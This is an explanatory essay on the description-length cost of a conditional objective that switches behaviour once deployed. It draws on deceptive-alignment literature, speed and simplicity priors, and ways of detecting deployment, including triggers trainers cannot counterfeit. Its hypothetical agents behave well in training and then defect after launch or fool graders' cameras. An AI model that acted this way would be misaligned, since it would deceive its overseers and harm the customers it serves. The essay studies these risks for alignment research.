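# Is a conditional goal nearly free when the network already represents its condition?

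## What does it mean for a condition to be nearly free?

A neural network trained to pursue one objective could instead learn that objective with an exception, such as "unless deployed". The two versions behave alike in training but differently afterwards. Researchers in AI alignment, who study whether AI systems learn the objectives their developers intended, disagree about how much less likely the exception makes the second version. Training seems to favour simple solutions, and an exception makes an objective longer to write down. But a capable network may already compute whether it is deployed, because that fact helps predict what happens next. The exception then needs little more than a reference to that existing computation.

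Suppose a company trains an agent to handle customer-support tickets, and graders reward it for every ticket it resolves correctly. Call resolving tickets correctly objective A. Objective B is to close as many tickets as possible, whether or not the customer still has the problem. An agent with a *conditional objective* might pursue A unless it is deployed, in which case it pursues B. This agent is not deployed during training, so it resolves tickets correctly and collects the same reward as an agent that simply pursues A. After launch, the agent with the conditional objective starts closing tickets unread, while the other keeps resolving them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a forum post about how training shapes an AI's motivations, makes the general point that very similar or even identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

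### Why more training environments leave the tie in place

Training on many products, languages and kinds of customer often exposes a wrong objective, but it can fail if the situations that would expose it are too rare. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a simulated mouse that should go to the cheese but could learn to go to the top-left corner, where the cheese usually lies. They call a training situation, or "level", non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for the rival goal is also optimal for the intended one, so the level provides no signal against the rival. If distinguishing levels are rare enough, ordinary training can produce a corner-seeking mouse. To prevent this, they use an adversary, a program that picks the levels where the agent's *regret*, its shortfall from the best achievable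 return, is largest. A corner-seeking mouse does badly when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary picks those levels. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum comes within ε of optimal under any mix of levels from the specified space.

The trouble lies in "from the specified space". Let d be 1 if the agent is deployed and 0 if not, and let R_A and R_B be the rewards that go with the two objectives. The conditional objective then has the reward

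R = (1 − d) · R_A + d · R_B.

If d = 0 in every level the company can build, then R = R_A in all of them for every policy, not only the best ones. These levels are therefore all non-distinguishing, and an agent that perfectly pursues the conditional objective has zero regret in every level the adversary can search. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that one may need other assumptions when all the levels accessible before deployment are non-distinguishing.

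A result from supervised learning makes the same point with an explicit construction. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, consider a classifier whose input has some features with a fixed relation to the label and others, the "environmental" ones, whose relation to it shifts from one environment to the next. The intended predictor uses only the fixed kind. They build a rival that does exactly this for inputs near any of the training environments, and relies on the environmental features as well everywhere else. It is "A, unless far from training, then B" in all but name. The rival matches the intended predictor on all but a fraction p of the training data, where

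p = exp(−n · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8),

n is the number of environmental features and ε (above 1) sets how far "near" reaches. With ε = 2 and 100 such features, p is about four in a million; with 1,000 features it is below 10⁻⁵⁴. No realistic amount of training data would tell the two apart. Yet in a sufficiently different environment the rival leans on the environmental features almost everywhere, and if their correlation with the label reverses there, it can be wrong on nearly every input.

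Variety does help in the linear version of their model, where having more training environments than environmental features forces the right answer. The non-linear version has no such guarantee unless the training environments roughly cover the space of possible ones. However, both this construction and the mouse theorem about ordinary training show only that a rival can fit, not that training would find it.

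In inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a reward function from behaviour, an experimenter can sometimes learn more by watching an agent across well-chosen environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an experimenter who can impose any dynamics on a fixed set of states can recover a non-constant reward function up to scale and shift with few experiments. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites later work with a similar conclusion under certain conditions. For the ticket agent, though, "any dynamics" would have to include dynamics that carry it into deployment. Amin and Singh also treat the more realistic case in which the experimenter sees only the agent's trajectories. In that case, only behaviour in the states the agent visited constrains the reward, and the ticket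 agent never visits a deployed state during training.

Trainers could respond by staging a deployment, with realistic customers and a queue that looks live. This can work because the agent's behaviour depends on the network's own test for deployment, and a good enough imitation would make that test return "deployed" during training. The agent would then start closing tickets unread, and the graders would mark it down. Such a wrong answer from the test is a *misfire*. The tie therefore survives only for conditions that the trainers cannot counterfeit. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who posts as evhub, argues that such conditions exist, since producing a situation can be harder than recognising it. The standard example, which Hubinger credits to Paul Christiano, is a test for the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a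 factoring challenge. Checking proposed factors takes one multiplication, while finding them takes an enormous computation. A support agent's test for deployment would presumably be cruder and easier to fool.

When more than one solution still fits the training data equally well, something other than the data has to determine which one the network learns. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which introduced the method that Rosenfeld and colleagues criticise, acknowledges that without prior knowledge there is no reason to expect a predictor to generalise beyond the inputs its training environments could produce. In machine learning, a training procedure's tendency to arrive at one solution when others fit just as well is called *inductive bias*. Hubinger gives the example of a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. When the colours are swapped,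 the network could classify by colour or by shape. According to Hubinger, it goes by colour, although both rules fitted the training data perfectly. Many such biases must be at work in a large network, but Hubinger claims to understand only two with any confidence, simplicity and speed. Simplicity seems the more relevant to an added exception.

### Bits, priors and things given for free

We can measure how simple something is by its *description length*, the number of bits needed to specify it in a fixed code. Suppose a code for four objectives for the ticket agent assigns 0 to "resolve correctly", 10 to "close as many as possible", 110 to "escalate everything" and 111 to "refund everyone". Their description lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. This is a *prefix code*, meaning that no code word is the beginning of another, so a reader can split a string of bits into code words without separators.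 For example, 100110 can only be read as 10, 0, 110. If the code used both 0 and 00 as words, 0000 would be ambiguous.

In a prefix code, the sum of 2^(−length) over all the code words never exceeds 1 (here it is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1), so these numbers can serve as probabilities. A *simplicity prior* weights hypotheses this way, halving the weight for each extra bit of description length, so in the toy code "resolve correctly" starts with twice the weight of "close as many as possible". Evidence then multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the data. For A against "A, unless deployed, then B", that ratio is exactly 1 however long training runs, so A keeps whatever advantage it started with.

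A four-word code is arbitrary. Algorithmic information theory replaces it with programs, defining the complexity K(x) as the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of ten thousand 1s has a tiny K because a one-line loop prints it, while a typical run of ten thousand coin flips has no description much shorter than itself. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives 2^(−K(x)) as a natural way to turn Occam's razor into a prior. The choice of programming language shifts K by at most a constant that does not depend on x. This shift matters little for long strings, but Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, warn that it makes a statement like "K(a) = b" not very meaningful on its own. That is a problem here because the quantity in dispute may be only a few bits.

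The whole dispute depends on *conditional complexity*, written K(x|y), which is the number of bits needed to specify x when y is already given. Grünwald and Vitányi describe y as an input that the program receives "for free". Suppose a list contains 1,024 passwords, each made of ten random letters. Writing out one password from scratch takes about 47 bits. Someone who already has the list needs only 10 bits to give the password's position, a number from 1 to 1,024. It would still take 10 bits if every password were a thousand letters long. A prior can also take into account what is given. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) sets out the conditional version, which assigns x a weight of about 2^(−K(x|y)).

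### From passwords to networks

In a trained network, the *world model* plays the role of the list. It is the part of the network that represents how its surroundings work, including its own situation. It is never a complete copy; *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) stresses that such a model need capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. There is some theoretical reason to expect a world model in any capable agent. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to generalise across a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that someone who knows the agent's policy and goals can extract the model from them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of their environment.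 Neither theorem guarantees that the model represents "deployed", or that the rest of the network can access that representation.

A *feature* is a property of the input or the situation that the network computes internally. For the ticket agent, features might include the customer's language or whether the account is overdue. A feature is a *represented feature* if later parts of the network can read its value without computing it again. A *pointer* is the set of bits that picks out one represented feature or concept from all those available, as the 10 bits pick out one password. In "A, unless deployed, then B", the *condition* is the test, "if deployed". The *branch* is the condition together with what applies when it holds, here "if deployed, close as many tickets as possible". This is a *dormant branch* because its condition never holds during training.

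Now let W be the world model. Both candidate agents need one, because nobody resolves support tickets without knowing a good deal about customers and software, and if they share the same W its length cancels out of the comparison. What remains is the difference

K("A, unless deployed, then B" | W) − K(A | W).

The first thesis concerns one part of that difference. *If the world model already represents whether the network is deployed, the condition lengthens the description of the objective only by a pointer.* The network has already learned to recognise deployment, from clues about live traffic and real customers, because this helps it predict its surroundings, and the exception can reuse that machinery. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, reasons this way about objectives in general, and Hubinger likewise holds the world model fixed across the candidates in his analysis.

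The second thesis is that *every added branch has a positive cost in description length, so a simplicity prior still favours the unconditional objective.* This is strictly true only of some codes. In a code that writes an objective as a base followed by a list of its branches, a longer list always takes more bits. Under K, a pair of things is at least as complex as either one alone only up to an additive constant, and adding to something can occasionally shorten its description. For example, a string of 1,048,576 ones (2 to the 20th power) is simpler than a string of 1,000,003. Still, only a peculiar language would give "resolve tickets correctly" a longer description than the same instruction with a clause attached.

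These two theses are compatible, although people often treat them as rivals. Suppose the ticket agent's network has 1,024 represented features and "deployed" is one of them. A pointer to it takes 10 bits. That is tiny compared with the billions of bits in the network's weights, so "nearly free" is a fair description. Under a simplicity prior, the same 10 bits divide the prior probability of the conditional objective by 1,024, and the bits needed for B and for the switch between the two objectives reduce it further. Someone who accepts both figures can still doubt that they matter, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights during training, may not weigh objectives by their length in this way. People still disagree about how many bits the whole branch needs and how that number affects the outcome of training.

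## Why would a condition the network already computes add so little length?

The first thesis is that a condition the world model already represents adds only the length of a pointer. Most of the argument for it comes from a theorem of algorithmic information theory.

### The chain rule

Take two strings, x and y. One way to print both is to run the shortest program for x and then a second program that produces y with the first one's help. The total length is K(x) plus the conditional complexity of y. Less obviously, no other method can beat this by more than a constant. *Algorithmic Statistics* gives the result, known as the *chain rule* or the additivity of complexity, as

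K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x*) + O(1).

Here x* is the shortest program for x, and O(1) stands for an error that stays below a fixed bound however long the strings are. Now let x be the world model W and let y be the objective. Write C for the conditional objective "A, unless deployed, then B". If both agents have the same world model, subtracting one total from the other gives

K(W, C) − K(W, A) = K(C | W*) − K(A | W*) + O(1).

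The length of the world model cancels out, along with the length of every feature inside it. Suppose it takes 200,000 bits to describe from scratch how to recognise deployment. The conditional objective must include all 200,000 bits if W lacks this test, but only the 10-bit pointer from earlier if W already contains it. In the second case, the 200,000 bits are still part of the agent, but they are also part of the agent that simply pursues A.

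The exception adds little length only if the network also uses the test for something else. The chain rule counts the test's length as part of W without making the test any shorter. If training on A alone would produce a smaller world model without the test, the two agents no longer share W, and the difference in length between them again includes the 200,000 bits.

The theorem is also too coarse to settle a dispute about ten bits. For plain complexity, a version in which programs need not form a prefix code, *An additivity theorem for plain Kolmogorov complexity* (Bauwens and Shen, 2011) gives the error in the original formula as O(log n) for strings of up to n bits. If W is a trillion bits long, log₂ n is about 40, and O(log n) allows any fixed multiple of that. The prefix version has only a constant error, but its condition is x*, the shortest program for x, where we want x itself. Having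 x* also gives us its length, K(x), which no general procedure can compute from x. According to *Algorithmic Statistics*, this extra information is, for some strings, almost as complex as the number K(x) itself, which could mean tens of bits for a trillion-bit world model. The chain rule therefore justifies ignoring the 200,000 bits, but comparing objectives that differ by ten bits requires fixing a particular code and counting.

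*A problem and three ideas*, a post about training AI systems to answer questions honestly, does such a count with invented figures. Its network has a world model of a trillion bits and a small "head" that turns the world model into answers. A head that gives the true answer takes 10,000 bits, because it has to specify how to translate the world model into ordinary language. A head that predicts what a human would answer takes 1,000 bits, because the world model already contains humans who speak the language. Both networks use the same world model, so the one with the second head is 9,000 bits shorter. That difference is about nine billionths of the network, but the post treats it as a serious obstacle because a simplicity prior would favour the second head, which repeats human mistakes.

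### Splitting an agent into parts

In 2022 Hubinger applied this accounting to whole agents, treating each as a world model, an optimisation procedure (a way of working out how to achieve a goal in that world) and an objective. An agent's description length is then roughly the sum of the lengths of these three parts. Every capable agent needs the first two, so Hubinger treats them as equal across the candidates and compares only the simplest objective of each kind. Hubinger offers the split as a concrete picture whose conclusions may generalise, and does not necessarily expect real networks to divide up this way.

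A network could then do well in training in several ways. Its weights could specify the trainers' aim in full, which takes more bits the more complicated the aim is. They could instead contain a pointer to the place where the world model represents that aim. Or the network could have an unrelated long-term goal, such as making paperclips, and work out that it should behave as the trainers want for now. Hubinger expects the unrelated goal to take the fewest bits when the trainers' aim is complex, because training does not favor any particular unrelated goal.

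A pointer can be hard to get right. Hubinger compares the problem to that of a duckling, which takes the first thing it sees to be its mother and is wrong if a human raises it. A network meant to do what its trainers want might similarly point to whatever a certain computer stores, or to whatever the person in a certain chair says. Each of these wrong pointers reduces performance in some training situation, so gradient descent may need many steps to find the correct one.

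An exception that stays dormant during training is easier to specify, because any condition that is false throughout training leaves performance unchanged. "No grader is attached" or "the customers are real" would work as well as "deployed". Suppose that 64 of the ticket agent's 1,024 features are false throughout training and true after launch. Picking one particular feature takes 10 bits, but picking any of the 64 takes only 4, since they make up a sixteenth of the list. But nothing in training steers the pointer towards those 64 either.

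A later paper, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), takes the relevant measure to be conditional complexity, roughly "description complexity given a good world model", because honest and deceptive networks both need a good world model to perform well. It applies this measure to a language model that predicts the next word of a text, where nearly all the difficulty lies in modelling the world that produced the text. Once the network has that world model, the remaining instruction, to minimise prediction error, is almost trivial to encode.

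They do not think every objective becomes short. "Satisfy human preferences" stays complex even with a perfect world model, because the description has to specify how to compute preferences from more basic facts. Even a pointer to human preferences in the world model might take many bits. How much length an objective adds therefore depends on whether the world model has already isolated the thing it refers to. "Deployed" seems a better candidate than "human preferences" because it is closer to a single fact about the agent's situation, but its boundary is also unclear. A pilot with fifty real customers might count as deployment or as another test, and the exception would apply according to how the existing feature classifies such cases.

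Hubinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical language model whose objective is to predict which data points are in its training set, "conditional on being in training". The objective needs the condition because there is no such training set once the model is in use. They list this objective among the plausible internal structures without counting the condition's bits separately.

Robert Kirk, commenting on Hubinger's post, objects to the claim that an honest objective must be longer than a deceptive one. To do well in training, a deceptive network also needs a world model that contains a full specification of the trainers' aim and a pointer to it that its planning can use. If this makes its world model longer than an honest network's, the deceptive network loses its advantage in length. If the two world models are equally long, the honest network can use the same pointer as its objective.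 Kirk imagines the world model, the optimisation procedure and the objective all drawing on one set of concepts. The objective would then be one of those concepts, or a weighted combination of several, and would be very simple to specify.

Kirk argues that deception is less likely than Hubinger thinks. But if an objective like "do what the trainers want" is short because the network already has the vocabulary to express it, then an exception like "unless deployed" is also short, provided that vocabulary includes a term for deployment.

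### How long is a pointer?

Carlsmith offers two rough estimates of how much objectives differ in length. The first is based on how many parameters a network needs to represent a concept at all. Suppose a network has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as "honesty", and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Then it uses at most 10 billion parameters for these concepts, or a million each on average. Carlsmith considers this quite conservative and notes that an unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words. With 500,000 concepts, the average would be at most 20,000 parameters each.

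A million parameters is an upper limit on the average, and an unusually demanding concept could need more. It is roughly how many parameters an exception would add if the network had to build a second copy of the concept. It doesn't apply to an exception that reuses the concept, because both agents already have it.

Carlsmith suspects that if a network already has a concept, it takes extremely little more to make the concept guide behaviour. Training may be able to repurpose the parameters that represent it. In Carlsmith's example, wabi-sabi (a Japanese idea of beauty in what is imperfect and impermanent) may take more parameters to represent than pleasure. But once a network has both concepts, it is not clear why pursuing wabi-sabi should take meaningfully more parameters than pursuing pleasure.

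The second estimate assumes that a network has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, that could serve as goals. There are 2⁵⁰ different strings of 50 bits, so each concept can have its own, and a reasonably efficient code needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If each bit takes one parameter, pointing to an average concept instead of the simplest one adds at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network. The assumption of 2⁵⁰ concepts is generous, since it gives that network more than a thousand concepts per parameter. A million concepts would need only 20 bits, and each doubling of the number of concepts adds one bit. How 50 bits affect a goal's odds under a simplicity prior is a separate question from how small a share of the network they take up.

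Some concepts can have shorter pointers than others. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes the Shannon–Fano code, which gives an item of probability p a code word at least log₂(1/p) but less than log₂(1/p) + 1 bits long, so frequent items get short code words. *How complex are myopic imitators*, a post about which kinds of AI a simplicity prior would favour, extends the idea to names inside a network. The name for "deployed" takes about 10 bits if one in every thousand references within the network's internal program is to that concept, and about 20 bits if only one in a million is.

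A single name can also replace a longer expression. In the post's example, an algorithm made of four 15-bit terms takes 60 bits to write out. But if the algorithm has a well-known name, the world model will probably contain a concept for it. Even if we know only that the algorithm is among the trillion most notable things, naming it takes about 40 bits. Publishing a description of an algorithm could therefore make a future network more likely to implement it. For this reason, the rest of the post's analysis is in a separate document, with the link in a simple cipher so that web crawlers will not collect it for training. People have written a great deal about AI systems that behave differently after deployment, so by this reasoning the condition of being deployed should have a short name.

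All of this assumes that the network resembles a program with named parts. *How complex are myopic imitators* explicitly assumes an internal "interpreter" that can run short algorithms written in the network's own vocabulary. Its author presented the analysis as a limiting case and was quite confident that the assumptions did not all hold for the deep learning systems of the time, which seemed to work more by circuits and interpolation.

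Carlsmith has similar doubts about the idea of a "goal slot" that holds a pointer to a concept. For some pointers to be longer than others, the network might need something like an internal database with the simplest concepts first. "Pleasure" might be entry 15 and "wabi-sabi" entry 125,355. In binary these numbers have 4 and 17 digits, so the second pointer would be 13 bits longer. But this assumes a particular way of storing and looking up concepts, and we would still need a reason to think that concepts that are easy to represent are also easy to point to.

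An agent's goals might be spread across its habits and reasoning rather than stored in one place, which Carlsmith calls "messy" goal-directedness. An agent that behaves well only until it can safely defect also has to reason about when to defect, and this reasoning could take extra parameters. Carlsmith still concludes that the differences in simplicity between objectives may be quite small, especially given a good world model, but expects the details of the 50-bit argument to be tricky. The estimate gives a reason to expect the added length to be small, but it is not a measurement.

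### From a target to a test

These estimates mostly concern pointers to a goal's target, which is something for the network to bring about. The exception in "A, unless deployed, then B" instead points to a condition for the network to check. Both require the network to have the relevant concept, but checking a condition also requires it to compute whether the condition currently holds.

A network that has read thousands of articles about companies launching AI systems may represent deployment in great detail without computing whether it is deployed itself. A pointer to that general concept would not provide a signal for switching between goals. Hubinger drew a similar distinction in 2022, describing language models that knew many facts about training processes but did not understand that they were in one.

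A target that adds little length therefore also adds little as a condition only if the network computes the current answer anyway, the part that chooses between A and B can read that answer, and reading it requires no new machinery. Each of these could fail for the ticket agent.

The agent is never deployed during training, so the correct answer to whether it is deployed is always "no". A network that assumed "no" would predict its surroundings as well as one with a working test. Training would therefore favor developing the test only if something else varied. Perhaps the training data includes records of other systems before and after launch, or obviously artificial tickets call for different predictions from realistic ones. The network could learn a general test from such contrasts and then apply it to itself. Experiments would have to show whether networks do this. If they do not, the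 exception has to supply some or all of the test.

Even a working test may come too late in the network to be useful. A neural network computes in layers, each using the output of earlier ones. If the answer about deployment first appears in layer 60, but layer 40 already determines how the network handles the ticket, the answer can't affect that choice in the same pass. The network would need an earlier copy of the test, so the exception would add something like Carlsmith's first estimate, up to about a million parameters, instead of a few dozen bits. A system that writes out its reasoning step by step is less limited by this, because later steps can use the results of earlier ones.

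The last requirement, that reading the answer needs no new machinery, is probably the easiest to meet. A competent support agent already replies in French to French customers and treats overdue accounts differently from paid-up ones, so it must have some way for a feature to change what it does. If the exception can use the same mechanism, it needs only a pointer to a different feature, plus the bits for objective B and for the switch itself. The exception needs a new mechanism if the existing one can change the agent's language but not its objective.

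When these requirements hold, specifying the condition takes about log₂ N bits, where N is the number of features that the choosing part of the network can read. N may be far smaller than Carlsmith's 2⁵⁰, because it excludes every concept whose current value is unavailable to that part.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* comes closest to explicitly taking the step from goals to conditions. The post writes agents as short programs. The honest program pursues a good stand-in for the trainers' objective. A second program has a list of "useful knowledge" that includes a test called is_deployed_in_world. If the test returns true, this program pursues the simplest objective available. Otherwise it behaves like the honest one. The post justifies the list by assuming that training pushes the network to discover both the training process and the outside world, which it calls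 reasonably likely if this knowledge helps with prediction or clarifies an ambiguous reward.

Even with the test on the list, the post does not treat the exception as free. The extra objective may have negligible length and the check may not be very complicated, but the program is still "at least slightly more complex" than the honest one, and slightly slower because it has to run the check. Since it does slightly worse on both measures, the post concludes that biases toward simplicity and speed will not naturally produce this kind of deception.

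The post also describes a deceptive program with no such test. It has one simple objective and works out each time that it must do well in training to reach the outside world. This agent could change its behaviour after launch without a conditional objective. It doesn't need the extra length of a branch, but it spends more time thinking.

The claim that the network already computes the condition is harder to defend for the post's own example, a check for the factors of RSA-2048. Resolving support tickets never requires multiplying two 1,024-bit numbers and comparing the result with a 2,048-bit one. Unless the network has memorised the challenge number, writing it into the condition takes about 2,048 bits, plus any machinery for the multiplication. A cruder test, such as whether the traffic looks live, is much more likely to be in the world model already, but a staged deployment could trigger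 it. A test based on the date or recent news might reduce both problems, because a support agent has to keep track of dates anyway, and trainers can invent next year's news but cannot reproduce the real news in advance.

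## What does the rest of the branch cost?

A pointer to "deployed" specifies only the condition. The description of "A, unless deployed, then B" must also include the "unless" and the objective B, and the network needs time to check the condition. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, posted anonymously no later than May 2022, argues most explicitly that these additions always count against the exception.

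The author distinguishes two ways for a network to become deceptive. It may acquire a bad objective early in training, before it understands its situation, and later protect that objective from correction. Or training may favour a deceptive network because it is simpler than an honest one that does equally well. The post is about the second possibility, so its argument depends on comparing lengths and running times.

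### Three programs and their lengths

The post compares the three short programs described earlier. The *honest program* pursues a stand-in for the trainers' objective. The *checking program*, like the ticket agent with the conditional objective, pursues the same stand-in until its test shows that it is deployed, then switches to the simplest objective available. The *planning program* has only that simplest objective and works out each time why it should do well in training.

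Writing c(x) for the description length of x, the post's totals come to:

c(honest) = c(get_base_obj) + c(mesaoptimize) + c(useful_knowledge)

c(checking) = c(honest) + c(simplest_obj) + c(is_deployed_in_world)

c(planning) = c(simplest_obj) + c(combine) + c(mesaoptimize) + c(useful_knowledge)

The routine `get_base_obj` produces the stand-in for the trainers' objective. `mesaoptimize` simulates candidate actions in a loop and keeps the best one. `useful_knowledge` is a list of facts about the world, and `combine` merges the training environment and the outside world into one planning problem.

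The checking program adds two positive terms to the length of the honest program, so it is always longer, however complicated the trainers' objective is. The planning program can be shorter than both because it doesn't store the trainers' objective. If get_base_obj takes 500 bits, the simplest objective 20 and combine 100, the planning program is 380 bits shorter than the honest one.

In the comments, the author says that the added costs are not exorbitant but are "strictly greater than not paying them". *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of this literature, describes a program with such a built-in test as only negligibly longer. A difference can be greater than zero and still negligible, so the first two claims don't conflict. Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, suggests that a subroutine for detecting deployment might add complexity, in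 which case the ordinary simplicity prior might penalise it.

### An item on the bill twice

The formula for the checking program doesn't quite match the post's code, because it counts is_deployed_in_world twice. In the code, is_deployed_in_world is an entry in the useful_knowledge list, and the formula already includes the length of that list as part of c(honest). The formula then adds c(is_deployed_in_world) as a separate term.

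The second charge would make sense if only the checking program had the test on its list. But the assumption that training teaches the network about its own situation applies to all three programs, so an honest network could well have the test too. In that case the test is on the common list, and the checking program needs only a pointer to it.

The formula also leaves something out. The code contains an "if" and an "else", and these lines have a length of their own. With both corrections, the difference becomes

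c(checking) − c(honest) ≈ c(pointer to the test) + c(switch) + c(simplest_obj).

This is still positive, so the author's conclusion about the sign still holds. The size changes a great deal if the test is long. The correction probably makes little difference for the RSA-2048 check, because few networks would need that check for anything else.

### Storing the trainers' objective or working it out

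One commenter proposed a program that the post had not considered. It has a built-in test for deployment, and during training it works out what the trainers want and does that, rather than storing their objective. This replaces c(get_base_obj) with c(simplest_obj) + c(is_deployed_in_world), so the program would be shorter than the honest one whenever the trainers' objective is complicated enough. The commenter expected that working out the objective would take almost no extra time in a competent network, which has to understand its environment anyway.

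The author replied that an honest program could use the same shortcut, with the sole objective of figuring out what is wanted in its environment and doing it. The author's example is a chatbot rewarded for pleasant customer service. An agent that wants to do whatever humans seem to want observes that they would like cordial service and provides it. An agent that wants paperclips must first notice that it can't make many now, conclude that it should do well in training so that it can make them later, and work out that this means pleasing its overseers. It then has to make the same observation about cordial service, which is no harder for one agent than for the other.

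To see what happened to the commenter's saving, suppose that storing the trainers' objective takes 500 bits, a routine for working it out takes 60, and a branch takes 54. These figures are invented.

| How the program gets the trainers' objective | Without a branch | With a branch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stores it | 500 bits | 554 bits |
| Works it out | 60 bits | 114 bits |

The commenter was comparing 114 bits with 500. Almost all of that difference comes from not storing the objective, and an honest program can also avoid storing it. Within each row, the branch adds 54 bits. The commenter eventually agreed that a program whose test never succeeds in training is at least as long as an honest program that works out the objective in the same way. They concluded that the deceptive program is "either slower or more complex".

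The planning program is harder to rule out on the grounds of length. The author argued that "figure out what the environment wants and do it" is a simpler goal than "I want X, and to get X I will figure out what the environment wants". The commenter answered that "I want X" is shorter than either, even in English. This seems right if the network can reconstruct the rest of the reasoning when needed instead of storing it. The planning program would then be shorter but need more thinking time. Another commenter worried that it still needs a pointer to the trainers' objective to do well in training. In the post's formulas, finding that objective adds time but no length.

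Some misbehaviour needs neither a branch nor a plan of this kind. A third commenter described an agent that learns to keep diamonds safe, discovers that its trainers judge it through cameras, and fools the cameras once it can. Its objective could have been the same all along, something like "the diamonds look safe on camera", with only its options changing. The author agreed that the argument does not apply to this agent. A ticket agent that had learned to make graders record a correct resolution would be similar, and a penalty on branches would not apply to it.

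### Running the test takes time

A *speed prior* favours programs that need less computation, just as a simplicity prior favours shorter ones. Writing t(x) for the running time of x, the post compares the three programs again:

t(honest) = t(get_base_obj) + t(mesaoptimize, training environment)

t(checking) = t(honest) + t(is_deployed_in_world)

t(planning) = t(combine) + t(find the trainers' objective) + t(mesaoptimize, training environment) + t(mesaoptimize, outside world)

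The checking program is longer than the honest one, and slower by the time it takes to run the test, so it loses however bits are weighed against seconds. The planning program saves bits but loses time, so whether it wins depends on how the two are weighed. The author suspects that storing a fact is usually more efficient than deriving it again, because a search has to try several wrong candidates before it finds the right one, but calls this intuition vague.

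The correction to the lengths also applies to the times. If, to predict its surroundings, the network computes whether it is deployed, the honest program takes that time too. The checking program then needs extra time only to read the answer, perhaps a single step. Colognese counts computation as misbehaviour only if it does not contribute to good performance. By that definition, a speed prior penalises a deployment test used only for the exception, but not one that also improves predictions.

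Carlsmith's estimate of the time needed for scheming (doing well in training in order to gain power later) concerns something closer to the planning program. Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If it needs at least ten steps to conclude that it should do well in training, and does nothing useful for its reward until then, it loses about 0.1% of the available computation. Carlsmith compares this with a simpler goal, which would save at most about a millionth of the parameters, and guesses that the lost time matters more. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". A network that reasons in parallel with its other work, or stores its conclusion from one input to the next, might lose much less.

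A stored exception avoids this reasoning, since the ticket agent doesn't have to work out why it should resolve tickets correctly during training, but it still has to get the test right. Carlsmith thinks that working out that scheming is worthwhile may be fairly easy, and that verifying that the moment to act has come may be much harder when humans are setting traps. He compares this to deciding whether to steal in a closely monitored state where the police keep trying to trick people into stealing. Staged deployments would therefore force the ticket agent to trade speed against accuracy. A crude test is quick but misfires, while one that weighs many clues takes more steps, and more bits unless the network already runs it for another reason.

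How much the extra steps matter also depends on what the trainers penalise. Colognese distinguishes between limiting the most computation a program may use on any input and penalising the average it uses across inputs. Suppose the ticket agent may take up to 100 reasoning steps per ticket, and a password reset needs 20. A five-step deployment test fits into the unused 80, so the limit doesn't discourage it on such tickets. A penalty on the average counts those five steps every time the test runs. But if the trainers count only sequential steps, even this penalty could miss a test that a wide network runs in parallel with its other work.

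The anonymous author proposes a training procedure based on the limit: start with very few rounds of thinking per action and add more only until the network performs well. The planning program would then run out of time, and the checking program would lose because it is slightly longer. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* warns that the procedure may need far too much computation to be practical, that "performs well" is a vague stopping point, and that a single increase in thinking time might allow honest and deceptive programs at once. The last problem seems most serious for the checking program, which may need only one more step than the honest one. Ordinary networks discourage the checking program even less, since they run the same number of layers on every input, even when the task needs fewer.

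### Pricing the ticket agent's exception

The length of the ticket agent's exception depends on the code, so the following estimate is only an illustration. Assume a larger network than the one with 1,024 features. It represents 2²⁴ features, about 16.8 million, and objective B is also one of 2²⁴ concepts it already has.

| Item | Assumption | Bits |
|---|---|---:|
| "Unless" | one of 32 ways to connect two objectives | 5 |
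| Pointer to "deployed" | one of 2²⁴ features | 24 |
| Polarity | B applies when the feature is on, or when it is off | 1 |
| Objective B | one of 2²⁴ concepts | 24 |
| **Total** | | **54** |

The polarity bit specifies which value of the feature triggers B. The description needs this bit because the network might represent "in training" rather than "deployed", and either feature can serve as the condition.

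The total grows slowly with the size of the network. Doubling the number of both features and concepts adds two bits, one for each pointer. With 1,024 of each, the exception would take 26 bits. With 2⁵⁰ of each, the number of concepts in Carlsmith's generous estimate, it would take 106 bits.

The number of bits the branch needs depends much more on whether the network already has the test. Suppose the network has no single feature for "deployed" but has many clues, such as whether payments clear and whether customers write back. It could build a detector by giving each clue a weight and adding them up. With a 24-bit pointer and an 8-bit weight for each clue, a detector that uses three clues takes 96 bits, and one that uses 312 takes 9,984. The second detector would raise the total from 54 bits to about 10,000. This is still far less than the 200,000 bits assumed earlier for a detector built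 from scratch, because the network already has the clues. "Represented" and "not represented" are therefore the two ends of a range, and a network that has nearly assembled the test can finish it with perhaps a hundred bits.

Objective B can vary just as widely in size. If the network has no single concept for "close as many tickets as possible", it might combine "maximise", "number of" and "closed tickets". Three pointers take 72 bits, and two connectives at 5 bits each bring B to 82 bits and the whole exception to 112. A B with ten parts takes 285 bits, for a total of 315. If B required a concept that the network lacked, the exception would have to include that concept. Carlsmith's ceiling of a million parameters for an average concept comes to 16 million bits at 16 bits per parameter.

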